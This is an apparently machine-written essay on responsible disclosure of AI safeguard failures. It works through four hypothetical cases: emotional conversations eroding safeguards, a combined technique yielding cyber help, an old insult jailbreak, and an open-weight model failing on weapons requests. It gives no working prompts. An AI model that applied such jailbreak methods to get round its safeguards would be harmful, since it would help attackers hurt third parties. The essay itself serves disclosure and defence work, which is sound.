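| A chatbot's safeguards weaken in long emotional conversations | The developer | Within days | Any self-harm methods in the replies, and anything that identifies a real person |
| A combination of known techniques gets serious cyber help from three companies' models | All three on the same day, through CERT/CC if she prefers | On a fixed date, at most 60 days later | The combination and the replies |
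| An old technique still makes a current model write insults | The developer, in one short message | Whenever she is ready | Usually nothing |
| An open-weight model's safeguards fail on weapons requests | The developer and the main hosting companies | After a week or two | The method and the replies, permanently |

In the case of the emotional conversations, her paper doesn't help any attacker, and the people at risk are the ones who would read the warning. Transluce would class this as a behavioural flaw. She should send her figures even to a developer that has admitted the general problem, and she could do so a few days before publication so that someone there can point out mistakes.

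Someone who works with suicidal patients might want a researcher to wait longer before publishing, because some users may depend on the chatbot and a frightening headline could make them stop using it abruptly with nothing to replace it. If the developer says it can have better crisis responses ready in two weeks, waiting seems reasonable. Others would reply that an unknown number of people will have bad conversations in the meantime. Neither side is likely to have the data to prove its case, and how long to wait may depend on how bad the failures are.

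Of the four cases, the cyber combination is the most like an ordinary software vulnerability, and an embargo should help most here. She should write to all three companies before joining any company's bug bounty, since its NDA might stop her from telling the others. Suppose one company blocks the combination after ten days, another asks on day 55 for an extra month, and the third has sent only an automated reply. Transluce's policy would let her grant the extra month if the company is making a good-faith effort. HiddenLayer treats a vendor that hasn't acknowledged a report within 15 days as non-responsive, and publishes details after 45 days.

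She probably shouldn't go that far with the silent company. Its silence ends her obligation to wait for it, but the hospital whose computers an attacker might break into has done nothing wrong. She can publish the failure rates and say that one developer never answered, while withholding the combination. People would disagree about whether she should name that developer. If she does, attackers will learn which model to try, but customers will also learn which company ignores reports, and the company may finally reply. The harder the combination was to find, the more reason she has to withhold the name for a while.

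Some people would skip the notice entirely for the insults, because a thumbs-down may be enough and one more message about a rude chatbot could delay a serious one. But the researcher knows the harm is low only for the requests she tried. A technique that gets a model to write insults may also get it to help with something much worse, and if she prints the working prompt, a reader can find that out. So before printing it, she should either test a few serious requests, with the care such testing needs, or leave the prompt out. A cautious person would leave it out, and a researcher who cares a great deal about reproducibility might do the extra testing.

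For the open-weight model, waiting a week or two before publishing gives hosting companies time to put a filter in front of the copies they run for many customers. Nobody can reach the people who downloaded the model privately. The developer can use the researcher's report when it trains the next version, but there is little point in delaying the paper until then.

Some people would publish the method for this model as well. They might argue that a jailbreak adds almost nothing, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and that other researchers need the method to build defences. The argument is fair for a weak model whose answers are no better than a textbook's. It is less convincing for a capable one, because retraining takes some skill and equipment, and typing in a published prompt doesn't. The method may also work on closed models that the researcher hasn't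 tested. She could share it privately with researchers who have a reason to need it, but she would have to decide whom to trust, and would probably end up favouring people at well-known institutions.
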